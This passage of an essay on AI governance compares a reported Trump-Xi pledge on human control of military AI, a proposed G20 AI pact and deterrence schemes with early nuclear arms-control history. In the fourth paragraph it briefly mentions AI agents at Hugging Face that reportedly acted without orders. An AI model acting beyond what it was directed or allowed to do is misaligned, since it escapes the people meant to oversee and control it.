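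VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major military action. A government that planned to ignore the promise could have made it just as easily, and the same is true of Xi's call for human control. Stalin spoke in favor of strict international control in 1946, while his engineers were building a bomb.

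The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to agree on an AI "pact" when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says that few people know what form the pact would take and that Burnham will probably begin with private talks. One person familiar with the plan compared it to a coalition of the willing, and another said that success would be a victory for middle powers. Stimson's doubts about proposals from many smaller nations apply to this plan, since Burnham needs both Washington and Beijing to support it.

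### The case against negotiated limits

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Critics often add that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a type of weapon. The early nuclear record partly supports this objection. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan became so elaborate largely because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes, and AI has far more peaceful uses than atomic energy had. The objection is weaker against a limit on one narrow activity, such as training above a certain scale. The hydrogen bomb proposal was similarly limited to one activity.

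Trump objects that regulation could destroy the technology's potential. Bessent adds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Byrnes relied on the atomic monopoly in much the same way and gained little from it. Defenders of the American lead can answer that the monopoly also did no catastrophic harm, and that the world survived for almost two decades without a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. But bombs do not act on their own, so that record offers little reassurance if the danger comes from AI systems that act without orders, as the agents at Hugging Face reportedly did.

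Other writers would rely on deterrence. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. Each country would know that its rivals could disable its AI infrastructure if it tried to dominate them through superintelligence. No one would have to sign a treaty, but each government would have to know how advanced its rivals' AI programs were. A country that misjudged a rival's program as badly as the CIA misjudged the first Soviet bomb might act too late, or attack over something harmless.

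McGuire's doubts are more practical. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the current relationship allows. He still thinks that talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.
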